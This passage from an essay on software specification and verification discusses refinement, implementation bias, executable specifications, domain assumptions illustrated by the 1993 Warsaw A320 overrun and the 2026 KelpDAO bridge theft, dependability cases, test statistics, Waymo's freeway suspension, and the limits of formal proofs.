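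Lamport conceded that liveness is useless in theory, because nobody lives forever, but he defended it on practical grounds. It is easier to prove that a program will eventually finish than that it will finish by a given time, and a program that never finishes won't finish soon enough. Checking liveness also exposes specifications that are too restrictive, which safety checks can miss because a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. But the person in the cold room needs a deadline, and a deadline is a safety property. The turnstile, for example, violates its deadline once 250 milliseconds pass without an Unlock signal.

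Both formulas describe interface behaviour. Replacing Push# with Enter# in the first gives the zoo's requirement, which uses the same logic but is about the environment.

### Refinement and the hidden queue

Engineers often write several specifications of one system, some more detailed than others. A detailed specification refines an abstract one if the abstract one allows every run that the detailed one allows. In logic, this is the implication *detailed* ⇒ *abstract*. The detailed version may need several steps where the abstract version needs only one, so the abstract version has to allow "stuttering" steps, in which none of its variables change.

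Lamport's *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables* (2019) uses the example of a queue of numbers. Put adds a number at the back, and Get removes the number at the front and reports it. In his specification, users can see the variable *op*, which holds the latest operation, but not the variable *queue*, which holds the stored numbers. Early on, some researchers objected that *queue* was an implementation detail and did not belong in a specification.

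Lamport replied that it is hard to describe first-in-first-out behaviour, even in English, without mentioning the state of the queue. He had found that specifying even simple systems by their visible behaviour alone did not work in practice. Besides, the author can hide the variable afterwards by writing

**∃** *queue* : *Spec*

This formula is true of a series of operations if some series of values for *queue* would make *Spec* true. It uses internal state to describe interface behaviour, so a machine can satisfy it without containing a queue.

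A programmer might build the queue from two lists. The machine adds new numbers to the back list, removes numbers from the front list, and occasionally moves a number from the back list to the front list.

| Step | Front list | Back list | Front list followed by back list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | empty |
| Put 5 | empty | 5 | 5 |
| Put 8 | empty | 5, 8 | 5, 8 |
| Move | 5 | 8 | 5, 8 |
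| Get, reporting 5 | empty | 8 | 8 |

The last column behaves just like the single queue. The Move step leaves that column unchanged, so Move counts as stuttering. A rule like this one for working out the abstract state from the real state is called a refinement mapping. To prove the design correct, the engineer shows that every step of the two lists either makes a permitted change to the last column or leaves it unchanged.

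Hiding the queue also reveals a flaw in the interface. If two Gets in a row both return 7, *op* has the same value after each, and without *queue* the second Get can't be distinguished from a step in which nothing happened. Lamport corrected this by adding a marker to *op* that flips with every operation. Jackson and Zave had similarly required, in their turnstile example, that the machine be able to tell shared events apart.

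Lamport eventually stopped recommending the hiding operator, and in *Advanced Topics* he explained that engineers didn't need it. They can leave *queue* visible and prove the refinement mapping directly, but a reader then has to know which variables describe what users will see and which only help explain it.

### Conditions that compare runs

Refinement preserves every condition on single runs, because the detailed specification only removes runs. But some important requirements, such as confidentiality, are not conditions on single runs.

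Suppose two machines each hold a secret digit, 0 or 1, and print a 0 or 1. The harmless machine can print either digit whatever its secret is, so it has four possible runs: secret 0 and print 0, secret 0 and print 1, secret 1 and print 0, secret 1 and print 1. The leaky machine always prints its secret, so it has only the first and last of these runs. Any condition on single runs that the harmless machine satisfies must allow all four runs, so the leaky machine satisfies it too. The leaky machine is even a refinement of the harmless one, because all its runs are also runs of the harmless machine.

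To rule it out, the specification has to compare runs, for example by requiring that for every run there is another with the same printed digit and a different secret. Computer scientists call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Lamport's definition of a property excludes hyperproperties, but he acknowledges that people want programs to satisfy many conditions that fall outside his definition.

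### Implementation bias

Lamport's queue shows that internal state in a specification can be harmless. Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who worked on VDM, gave an exact test for when a specification has too much of it, and is therefore biased. A VDM specification describes a set of possible states and the operations that users can perform. It is biased if it has two states that users cannot distinguish by any sequence of those operations.

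A club's membership is a set of people, but a specification might model it as a list. *Join* adds a person to the end of the list unless they are already on it, *Leave* removes them, and *IsMember* returns whether they are on it. If Ann joins before Bob, the state is [Ann, Bob]. If Bob joins first, it is [Bob, Ann]. These are different states in the specification, but any sequence of these operations gives the same answers from both. The specification is biased because it includes an order that no user can observe.

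The bias matters when somebody builds the system another way. A programmer might keep a directory of everyone in town with a tick beside each member. This program is correct but fails the usual VDM proof. The proof needs a function that computes the specification's state from the program's, and the ticks do not record who joined first. Jones gave a more general proof rule that accepts the program, but its proofs are harder. The specification's author could instead model the membership as a set, which has no order, or require the list to be alphabetical, so that each set of members has only one possible list.

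Bias depends on the operations. If the club adds an operation that expels the longest-standing member and announces the name, users can observe the order and the list is no longer biased. Conversely, Jones described a queue whose users can only add items, discard the front one without seeing it and ask whether the queue is empty. Its specification needs only the number of items.

Jones reported that people who applied the test to existing specifications found very few that were biased. He also thought bias was sometimes worth having. Drawing on Michael Jackson's books, he argued that if nobody knows yet which operations users will want, a state that fits today's operations too closely can make it almost impossible to add others. For example, the club that kept only ticks cannot start expelling people by seniority, because it has lost that information.

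A biased specification can also be the clearest one. Lamport described a machine that reports the average of all the numbers it has received. The natural specification keeps the whole list, but a program needs only the sum and the count. Once the machine has reported its average, a list of 1 and 3 and a list of 2 and 2 lead to the same later answers, so the specification is biased in Jones's sense. No refinement mapping exists, because the program does not keep the list. Lamport's solution is to add a history variable, an imaginary record of past inputs, to the program's description for the proof.

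### Why people write out the steps anyway

Many specifications prescribe a whole procedure. Steps are often easier to think of than properties. For example, most people could explain how they sort a hand of cards, but fewer could define precisely what a rearrangement is. Future users can also try out a procedure before anyone writes the real program. When the code follows the same steps as the specification, an engineer can prove that the two match one step at a time.

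Sometimes the steps of an algorithm matter in themselves. Marron and Harel note that someone may write an algorithm to contrast one way of solving a problem with another, so replacing its steps with an equivalent library function would defeat the purpose. They also distinguish carrying out an algorithm faithfully from getting a correct result.

Researchers once disagreed about whether specifications should be executable. Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued in 1989 that they should not be, because executability would force specifiers to include algorithmic detail, tempt programmers to copy the specification's structure, and produce one particular answer where several would do. They also thought it would make a program harder to prove correct if its data structures or method differed from the specification's. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied that incorrect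 software was a worse problem than restricted notation, and that users needed to try out a specification to learn whether it described what they wanted.

To make his case, Fuchs translated Hayes and Jones's examples into a logic programming language. His sorting specification contains only the properties given above, that the output is in order and rearranges the input. The computer runs it by generating rearrangements until it finds one that is in order. This is too slow for long lists, since ten items have 3,628,800 arrangements and 20 have about 2.4 × 10^18, but it is fast enough for trying out small cases. Fuchs had to add to some of the examples, such as the greatest common divisor, which needed an upper limit so that the search would end.

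*Agile specifications* (2009) suggested that advances over the previous 20 years might have made it possible to execute programs that mix ordinary code with specifications of this sort. Wanting to run a specification is therefore a weaker reason for writing out steps than it first appears. Fuchs conceded that being able to run a specification does little to help prove a program correct against it.

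A specification that prescribes steps rules out correct programs that use different ones. Euclid's algorithm, for example, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. For 1,000,000 and 1, this takes 999,999 subtractions. A newer version uses the remainder from division and needs only one division, but it would violate a specification that prescribed the subtractions.

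The other drawback of specifying internal steps is that the same mistake can end up in both the specification and the code. Suppose a sorting specification describes inserting each item in turn into its place among the earlier ones, but accidentally stops one item too soon. A programmer who follows it will write code that turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 3, 2]. Someone could prove that this code carries out the specified steps, but would discover the mistake when trying to prove that the output is in ascending order.

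AI coding agents have revived the argument over whether a precise specification is just code. The blog Haskell for all complained that Symphony, a specification document meant for such agents, reads like code in some places and is code in others. It argued that any document precise enough to generate a working program reliably will end up this way. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* disagrees, arguing that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, while code is just one of them. Sorting supports the second view, because two clauses, that the output is in order and that it has the same elements as the input, specify the result and leave the method open. But few programs can be described so briefly, and someone specifying a complicated tool may find no better description than its steps.

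### Putting the environment into the vocabulary

Jones's test treats two states as the same if no operation can distinguish them, and operations take place at the machine's boundary. Removing all bias from a specification therefore leaves a description of interface behaviour and brings it no closer to describing effects. The thermostat's rule, to send the command whenever *r* < 19, is free of bias because it has no internal state, but the person by the far wall is still cold when the thermostat follows it.

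The rule mentions only the sensor reading *r*, so it cannot distinguish a warm room from a cold one, as users can, if both give the same reading. This can happen when the sensor is beside the radiator. A biased specification has the opposite fault, because it separates states that look the same to users.

A specification can state the effect only if it has a variable for it. If *T* is the temperature by the far wall, □(*T* ≥ 19) is an ordinary safety property, no harder to write in TLA+ than a formula about readings. Proving it still requires the domain assumptions *W*, now written as formulas in the same language.

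Lamport asks engineers to state similar assumptions about the environment even when a program only does arithmetic. Euclid's algorithm gives wrong answers if the operating system can change its variables freely, so the engineer has to state that the operating system won't. Lamport considers unexpected behaviour by the environment a serious source of errors, and thinks engineers learn which questions to ask by describing what the environment can do. If the environment is an operating system, they can ask the people who wrote it. For the thermostat, someone has to inspect the room, for example to see whether the window is open in January.

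## Systems that met their specifications and failed

The sensor beside the radiator is easy to check, and a mistake there only leaves somebody cold. Similar mistakes have had worse results. An airliner overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993, and thieves took about $292 million from a cryptocurrency service called KelpDAO in April 2026. In both cases, the designers had used a signal as a proxy for a fact about the world. The system responded to the signal as specified, but the signal no longer matched the fact.

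### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people.

An A320 slows down on a runway using wheel brakes, thrust reversers that turn the engines' exhaust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are panels that destroy the wings' lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Opening the spoilers or reversers in flight could be disastrous, so interlocks keep them shut until sensors indicate that the aircraft has landed.

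Software engineers' accounts of this accident usually focus on the wheels. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson wrote that the software disabled reverse thrust unless it was receiving pulses from turning wheels. The tyres slid on a film of water on the runway, so the wheels did not turn and the software "dutifully" kept reverse thrust off. Jackson said that his account was simplified and referred readers to the accident report.

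In fact, the spoilers would open if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers depended only on the shock absorbers, each of which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress. Wheel rotation also determined when the brakes could start.

The pilots had banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, about nine seconds passed before the left shock absorber compressed enough for the computer to treat the aircraft as having landed.

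| Seconds after first contact | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right leg touches down |
| 4 | 1,110 m | 164 knots | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left leg registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully open |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Runway ends |

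The false domain assumption was that both main legs are carrying weight whenever the aircraft is on the runway. The converse, that the aircraft is on the runway whenever both legs are carrying weight, was true throughout. The interlock therefore prevented reverse thrust in flight, which was its designers' main worry. But the pilots could not override it when it wrongly blocked reverse thrust on the runway.

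The interlock was one of several things that went wrong. Air traffic control had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed. The wind then shifted behind them. At touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the landing limit of 10, and the pilots did not react to it on their displays. The aircraft had worn tyres and touched down on a wet runway, about 420 metres beyond the normal point. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, but said that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had also influenced what the crew did.

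Leyman (1996) complained in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that people argue about the computer's part in such accidents without the numbers needed to judge it. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate. After the left leg registered contact, the aircraft slowed from 79 to 37 metres per second over the remaining 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of about 1.9 metres per second squared. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have needed about 1,990 of the 2,030 metres available. If it had touched down at the normal point, with the same nine-second delay, it would have had 420 more metres and needed about 360 of them. Both margins are too narrow to rely on, especially as the braking weakened by about 30% near the end of the runway. But the delay and the long landing seem to have mattered about equally.

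### The KelpDAO loss

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which its owners can move between blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record who owns what. A program on one blockchain cannot read data on another blockchain, so a transfer needs a bridge. The owner deposits tokens on the source chain, and the bridge releases the same number on the destination chain. KelpDAO's bridge used a messaging system called LayerZero. A verifier run by the company behind LayerZero checked that each deposit had taken place and signed a message confirming it. When a program on the destination chain received a message with a valid signature, it released the tokens.

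On 18 April 2026, a cross-chain bridge released 116,500 rsETH for a deposit that nobody had made. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, found that the message triggering the release had no corresponding transaction on the source chain.

LayerZero traced the attack to 6 March, when somebody tricked one of its developers and stole the developer's session credentials. The attackers used these to reach the servers that supplied the verifier with data about the source chain, and altered two of them. The altered servers sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the monitoring showed nothing unusual. The attackers then flooded an outside provider with traffic until the verifier could get data only from the two altered servers. LayerZero and the security firms it hired attribute the attack to a North Korean group.

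LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), which came out the next day, maintained that the protocol had "functioned exactly as intended". This is defensible as a statement about the specification. The rule was to release tokens on receipt of a valid signature, and the signature was valid. What the rule relied on was a chain of three assumptions:

- If the signature is valid, the verifier signed the message.
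- If the verifier signed the message, its servers reported a deposit.
- If its servers reported a deposit, somebody made one.

Only the last of the three was false. A proof that nobody can forge a signature would have supported the first but been irrelevant to the other two.

The requirement that tokens released never exceed tokens deposited has the same form as the zoo's requirement that entries never exceed payments. The forged message was equivalent to a metal washer in the coin slot. The bridge received a signal when there had been no deposit, which is the opposite of the error at Warsaw, where the A320 was on the ground but the signal was missing. The remedies therefore conflict. Requiring a second signature would have made the bridge safer, but requiring a second compressed leg delayed the A320's reversers. To decide whether a system should require more evidence or less, an engineer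 needs to know which of these errors occurred, not only that the signal was unreliable.

Before the theft, each company could hold the other responsible for the assumption that one verifier was enough. Afterwards, they at first blamed each other. LayerZero said that Kelp had ignored its advice to use several independent verifiers. Kelp replied that the attackers had broken into LayerZero's infrastructure, which Kelp had not helped build or run. OpenZeppelin noted that single-verifier configurations were common and appeared in default reference materials. In May, LayerZero conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone on high-value transactions, as The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reported. LayerZero now refuses to be any application's only verifier.

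Adding verifiers replaces the assumption that one verifier has not been deceived with the assumption that they have not all been deceived at once, which is safer if they really are independent. LayerZero had also described its two altered servers as independent, running on separate clusters with no direct connection, but the attackers got into both. Unlike accidental causes of failure such as bad weather, attackers look for the weak point in a design, and these attackers also made sure that the monitoring tools reported nothing wrong.

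### Stating the property in the world's terms

Daniel Jackson's remedy builds on Michael Jackson's view of requirements, which he credits. Developers should start by naming a system's critical properties, the few things that must hold even if much else goes wrong, and should state them in terms of the physical world when the system's purpose is physical. His main example is a radiotherapy machine. Engineers could write its critical property at any of four places:

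1. The code computes the beam settings correctly.
2. The right signal reaches the device that generates the beam.
3. The beam's intensity stays within a limit.
4. The patient does not receive an excessive dose.

He chose the last, arguing that the closer a property is to the software, the weaker its connection with what users care about. For example, a beam within its intensity limit can still deliver too much if it stays on for too long.

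Jackson preferred properties to lists of functions. The critical property of a police database might be that it logs every access by a user. Even if a developer perfected the logging functions, the database could still fail to log an access made through a function that nobody thought of as related to security. Jackson believed that the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for secure products, made this mistake by concentrating on security functions.

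Choosing a few critical properties also means accepting failures in the others. The radiotherapy machine may break down and patients may have to go home, but it must not overdose them. An online shop may lose items from a basket, but it must never charge the wrong amount. Jackson suggested asking which properties are not critical, because a team that cannot answer has probably not identified the critical ones.

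Jackson claimed only that engineers might have examined the flawed assumption at Warsaw more carefully if the property had been about being on the ground. His version of the assumption was about wheel pulses, but the argument also applies to shock absorbers. Suppose the property is that the reversers open when the aircraft is on the runway and the pilot selects reverse thrust. To derive this from the interlock, an engineer has to write down the assumption that an aircraft on the runway has both legs compressed. Anyone who knows how pilots land in a crosswind could then object.

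However, wording about the world can also hide an assumption. The A320's operating manual told pilots that the spoilers extend "at MLG touch down", meaning when the main landing gear touches the runway. This reads as a statement about the aircraft and the ground, although the system was really responding to its sensors. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, analysed the manual's description and recommended using two names wherever it had one. The actual touchdown would keep its name, and the computer's version would become "sensed-MLG-touch-down". Once there are two names, somebody has to say how they are related. With only one, a reader has no reason to suspect that they could differ. (The manual describes the finished aircraft for its crew, so it does not show how Airbus wrote the original requirement.)

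"On the ground" is vague. For those nine seconds the A320 had at least one leg on the runway while its wings still carried much of its weight. Anyone testing the assumption would first have had to decide whether that counted as being on the ground. A specification could avoid the question by stating an effect even further from the software, that the aircraft stops before the runway ends. That is probably the better critical property, but no designer of an interlock could guarantee it, because it also depends on the approach speed, the tailwind, the water and the pilots' choice to land at all.

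On balance, Jackson's claim is plausible, provided that the engineers distinguish the fact from the signal and someone on the project knows about crosswind landings. The claim can't be tested directly, because nobody can repeat the original design of the A320.

### Making the case

A critical property about the world is only as good as the argument for it. Daniel Jackson chaired the committee behind the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which recommended that developers supply a dependability case: an argument, with evidence, that the system's own properties and the assumptions about its environment together give the critical property. This is *W*, *S* ⊢ *R* with supporting documents. A simplified case for the radiotherapy machine might have these links:

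| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The code computes settings that match the prescription | Proof, automated analysis and tests |
| The device delivers the dose that the settings call for | Measurements by a hospital physicist |
| Staff treat the right patient, in the right position | Procedures, training records and observed error rates |
| The prescribed dose is itself safe | Review by a second doctor |

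Jackson asked that such a case be auditable, complete and sound. An auditable case is one that an outsider can check, and the committee's rule of thumb was that reviewing it should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it. A complete case lists every assumption the developers cannot justify, along with whoever is responsible for it. In a mass-market product, these assumptions become disclaimers, such as a warning that an infusion pump may fail under water. In a sound case, the argument does not infer full correctness from a handful of tests or assume without reason that two components fail independently. Independence would have been hard to justify for LayerZero's pair of servers.

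People are components of a system too, so if the critical property depends on what operators do, the committee wanted the dependability case to estimate how likely they are to do it. The American warship *Yorktown* lost its control and propulsion network in 1997 after an officer typed a zero into a database field. The Navy attributed the failure to human error and trained its managers to avoid entering zeros. A dependability case would have stated the assumption that nobody ever enters a zero, and a reviewer would surely have questioned it.

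Drawing the system's boundary also takes judgement. The committee described emergency patients connected to a dozen or more devices, each of which is meant to steady one measurement, such as heart rate or breathing. Their designers worked separately, but the devices affect one another through the patient's body. Each device could have an excellent case even if nobody had made one for the combination.

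The code is seldom the least reliable part of a system. Jackson cited the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's analysis of fatal accidents blamed on software, which attributed only 3% of them to coding errors. The committee likewise judged that systems fail far more often because they encounter conditions their specifications did not cover than because of simple bugs. Low numbers like MacKenzie's may partly reflect the effort that programmers already put into code, so they don't justify neglecting it. They do suggest that an hour spent with the hospital physicist may improve safety more than another hour spent on the code.

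### Direct evidence and certified processes

Many certifiers use process-based certification, in which the developer shows that the team followed prescribed practices. The avionics standard DO-178B, for instance, required an expensive form of test coverage, though according to Jackson, studies had yet to establish its benefits. In goal-based certification, the developer chooses the methods but must provide direct evidence that this particular system has the properties claimed for it. Britain's Ministry of Defence had moved towards this by asking contractors for "software reliability cases".

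The committee explained why a good process is weaker evidence of quality for software than for manufactured goods. A factory makes thousands of copies of one part, so inspecting a sample shows how well the process works and what to expect from the rest. Software teams rarely make the same thing twice, so one success is little evidence that the next product will be good, and even an excellent organisation can produce a badly flawed program. Jackson gave the example of a radiotherapy machine in Panama, certified by the US Food and Drug Administration, whose poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in 2001.

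Process is still useful. In 2003 officials certified one version of an electronic voting system, but a different version was installed in the voting booths. No argument about the certified version could have revealed this mistake. Jackson accepted that organisations with burdensome processes seem to produce more dependable software. He suspected that the cause was social, because such organisations attract and reward careful people. He concluded that certifying only the product makes no more sense than certifying only the process.

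A dependability case also doesn't guarantee that its assumptions are true. Airbus could have submitted a well-organised case stating that both landing gear legs compress promptly on landing, and an auditor with no experience of crosswinds might have passed it. Jackson thought that an auditor needed to be familiar with the general domain but not an expert in the particular application. That keeps audits affordable, but the Warsaw accident is a reason to doubt that it is enough. A case does provide a written claim that others can dispute and the name of whoever made it, which neither Kelp's customers nor the passengers in Warsaw had.

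### How many successes are enough?

Another approach is to observe outcomes instead of relying on an argument. If a system works often enough, perhaps it doesn't matter whether anyone can explain why.

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction *p* of its runs, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs enough runs that a system with exactly that rate would have no more than a 1% chance of passing them all:

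0.999^*n* ≤ 0.01

*n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

So 4,603 runs without a failure are enough, which Jackson rounds to about 5,000. The "99%" describes the test and is not the probability that the system is good. A worse system would be even less likely to pass.

The number of successful runs needed is roughly 4.6 divided by the claimed failure rate. A claim of one failure in a million runs needs about 4.6 million successes, and one failure in a billion hours needs about 525,000 years of operation. Jackson reports that after finding ten bugs, a tester would need nearly 20,000 further runs without a failure to support the original claim, since finding bugs is evidence that there are others. The US Federal Aviation Administration once specified an air traffic control system with no more than three seconds of downtime a year. Collecting the data to check this would have taken ten years, and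 the agency later relaxed the limit to five minutes.

Even 4,603 successes support the claim only if the runs resemble real use and the tester can recognise a failure. A test that checked whether the A320's interlock responded to its shock absorbers as specified would have recorded a success at Warsaw.

The calculation also doesn't measure reliability under particular conditions. Suppose that a system fails every time it meets a situation that comes up once in 10,000 runs. Its chance of passing all 4,603 tests is still 0.9999^4,603, or about 63%. The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had made about 6,700 flights. If it had never overrun a runway before, that record was more than enough to support the one-in-a-thousand claim. One overrun per thousand landings would be a dreadful rate for an airline. Few of the aircraft's earlier landings can have combined a tailwind, a wet runway and a touchdown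 on one leg.

### Waymo's average and its freeway suspension

Driverless taxis have produced far more outcome data than most safety-critical software ever does. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's comparison with human drivers, which found 841 fewer crashes causing injury. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

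The result depends on how Waymo estimated what human drivers would have done. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, called the result promising but advised caution about the method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is consistent with it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

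This is strong evidence of a kind that a dependability case cannot supply. It measures an effect that people care about, on real roads. If a Waymo engineer made a false assumption about rain or cyclists and someone was hurt as a result, the total includes that crash even if nobody wrote the assumption down.

Yet on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incursions in May had led to a restriction and to corrective steps by Waymo, but the incursions continued. The DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo Is Banned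 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that it had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas.

The average and the ban are compatible. A car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count, although the workers would certainly call it a failure. Closed freeway lanes must also make up a tiny share of the 271 million miles, so the cars could mishandle every one without changing the crash total much. Each time Waymo corrects its software, the miles already driven become evidence about a slightly different system.

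The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. To show from driving alone, with 99% confidence, that its cars enter fewer than one in a thousand of the freeway closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 4,600 encounters without an incursion. Its driverless cars cannot collect any on California's freeways while the restriction lasts. The company could use simulations, closed tracks or human safety drivers instead, but then someone would have to argue that cars that stay out of a simulated closure will also stay out of a real one.

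## What proofs about software have covered and missed

Proofs about software have the same limitation as tests on a simulated road closure, because they concern a mathematical description of a program and not the physical computer that runs it. In the 1980s Brian Cantwell Smith and James Fetzer argued that computer scientists were therefore claiming too much for their proofs. Others have since searched several verified systems for faults, and their findings give a better idea of how much the limitation matters in practice.

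### Smith on models and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen, and it was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers on duty doubted the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof that the software was correct would have prevented the false alarm. He thought not, for these reasons:

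1. A computer acts on the world by way of a model, which its designers write into its program and data. A traffic light's model might be that a vehicle is whatever triggers the metal detector under the road.
2. Every model leaves things out, and it would be useless if it didn't. The traffic light's model leaves out bicycles, which contain too little metal.
3. The computer's actions take place in the real world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
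4. Programmers write the specification and the program in terms of the same model, and a proof of correctness shows only that the two agree.
5. Such a proof therefore cannot show that the model fits the world.

Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He distinguished the problem of the moon, which nobody could have found by thinking harder about the program, from the more familiar problem of a specification that omits something its author wanted. A program that has to find two numbers whose product is 14 can return 1 and 14, and if the author then rules out 1, it can return −1 and −14. This resembles the missing clause in the sorting example, and the author can fix it by thinking harder about numbers.

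He also noticed that specifications tend to move away from effects because designers cannot say formally what a human operator will do. They specify the system relative to the operator's actions instead, and end up proving that the machine will raise the voltage on a certain wire, when they wanted it to launch a missile only if the attack is real.

Smith's first four steps are hard to dispute, and the fifth applies to Jackson and Zave's domain assumptions too, since *W* is also a model. But he also saw no reason to believe that a formal specification and proof would have revealed the problem with the moon, which seems too pessimistic. To prove that the alarm sounds only for missiles, an engineer would have to assume that only missiles return strong echoes, and an astronomer who read this might well have objected. If the specification mentioned only radar signals, the proof would not need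 that assumption.

### Fetzer and his critics

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory. Bevier, Young and a different Smith condensed his argument into three premises, which Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reported:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program will perform.
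2. This is possible for algorithms, which are abstract and which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which machines can execute.
3. Trying to guarantee reliability when no guarantee is available gains little and risks a great deal.

Fetzer accepted this wording, as long as the first premise was read as the view of verification's supporters. He defended the second by pointing out that a computer is a physical system. People can know how it will behave only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a mathematical proof.

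Ten researchers replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called the first premise a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had done so in 1969, when he called programming an exact science in which people could find all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that Barwise had quoted this without Hoare's qualification, "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and that deduction could establish the consequences only in the model.

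Bevier and his co-authors disputed the second premise. They thought the difference between a physical logic gate and the function that describes it was too small to matter, and that anyone who denied the connection would have to give up physical science as well. Barwise likewise treated verification as applied mathematics. Nobody can prove that a model of the solar system fits the planets, but astronomers have good reason to trust its predictions. He judged that models of computers were better than most models.

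Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, claimed a much shorter refutation. If a specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, even a program running on a physical machine. This shows that "impossible" was too strong, but the proof is useless because it guarantees nothing about what the program does.

The disagreement about what proofs can deliver turned out to be small. In a 1990 newsgroup post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, Fetzer wrote that a proof gives inconclusive evidence of how a program will perform and should be one of several methods of assessment. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him, could disagree with "effectively none of it". Paulson's *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) concluded that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing.

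Barwise's most useful point was that models fit reality better in some parts of a system than in others. Proving that a program computes an algorithm requires a model of the computer, but proving that the whole system does its job also requires a model of its surroundings and users, including what the users believe about the program and want from it. He considered modelling these much harder than modelling the solar system.

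### Where the proof stops

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a proof's conclusion to hold when the program runs. It normally includes the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. *Correct and Computable Specifications in Lean* (Sorensen, 2026) suggests asking about the verification boundary, the trusted computing base and the specification's unstated assumptions before relying on a proof.

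Proofs can leave out a good deal even in a thoroughly verified system. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein what engineers still test in seL4, a small operating system kernel whose functions are all verified. Klein's list included code that the proofs assume is correct, configurations that nobody has verified, timing, and whether the interface is the one its designers intended.

HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, shows how much a small unverified part can matter. Researchers wrote 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C, little more than 1% of the total, connect the generated code to particular platforms. Bhargavan (2026), who helped to build HACL\*, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over nine years the team twice found errors in the specifications,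 but users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code.

### Searching compilers and distributed systems

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program should. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested it along with mainstream compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers. In CompCert they found errors in the unverified front end, which reads the source code, but none in the verified optimisation passes. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong output from the version of CompCert then in development.

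They did find a fault in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model did not limit a number that has to fit into 16 bits of an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor cannot represent. The assembler, which runs next, rejected it.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code connecting the protocols to the network and the operating system, and the other five were in specifications and the tools that ran the proofs. In one system, the proof assumed that the network would never deliver a packet twice, but the underlying network protocol can. Because most of the bugs were in or near the connecting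 layer, they built a toolkit to test it, which detected 13 of the 16 automatically.

### The lean-zip experiment

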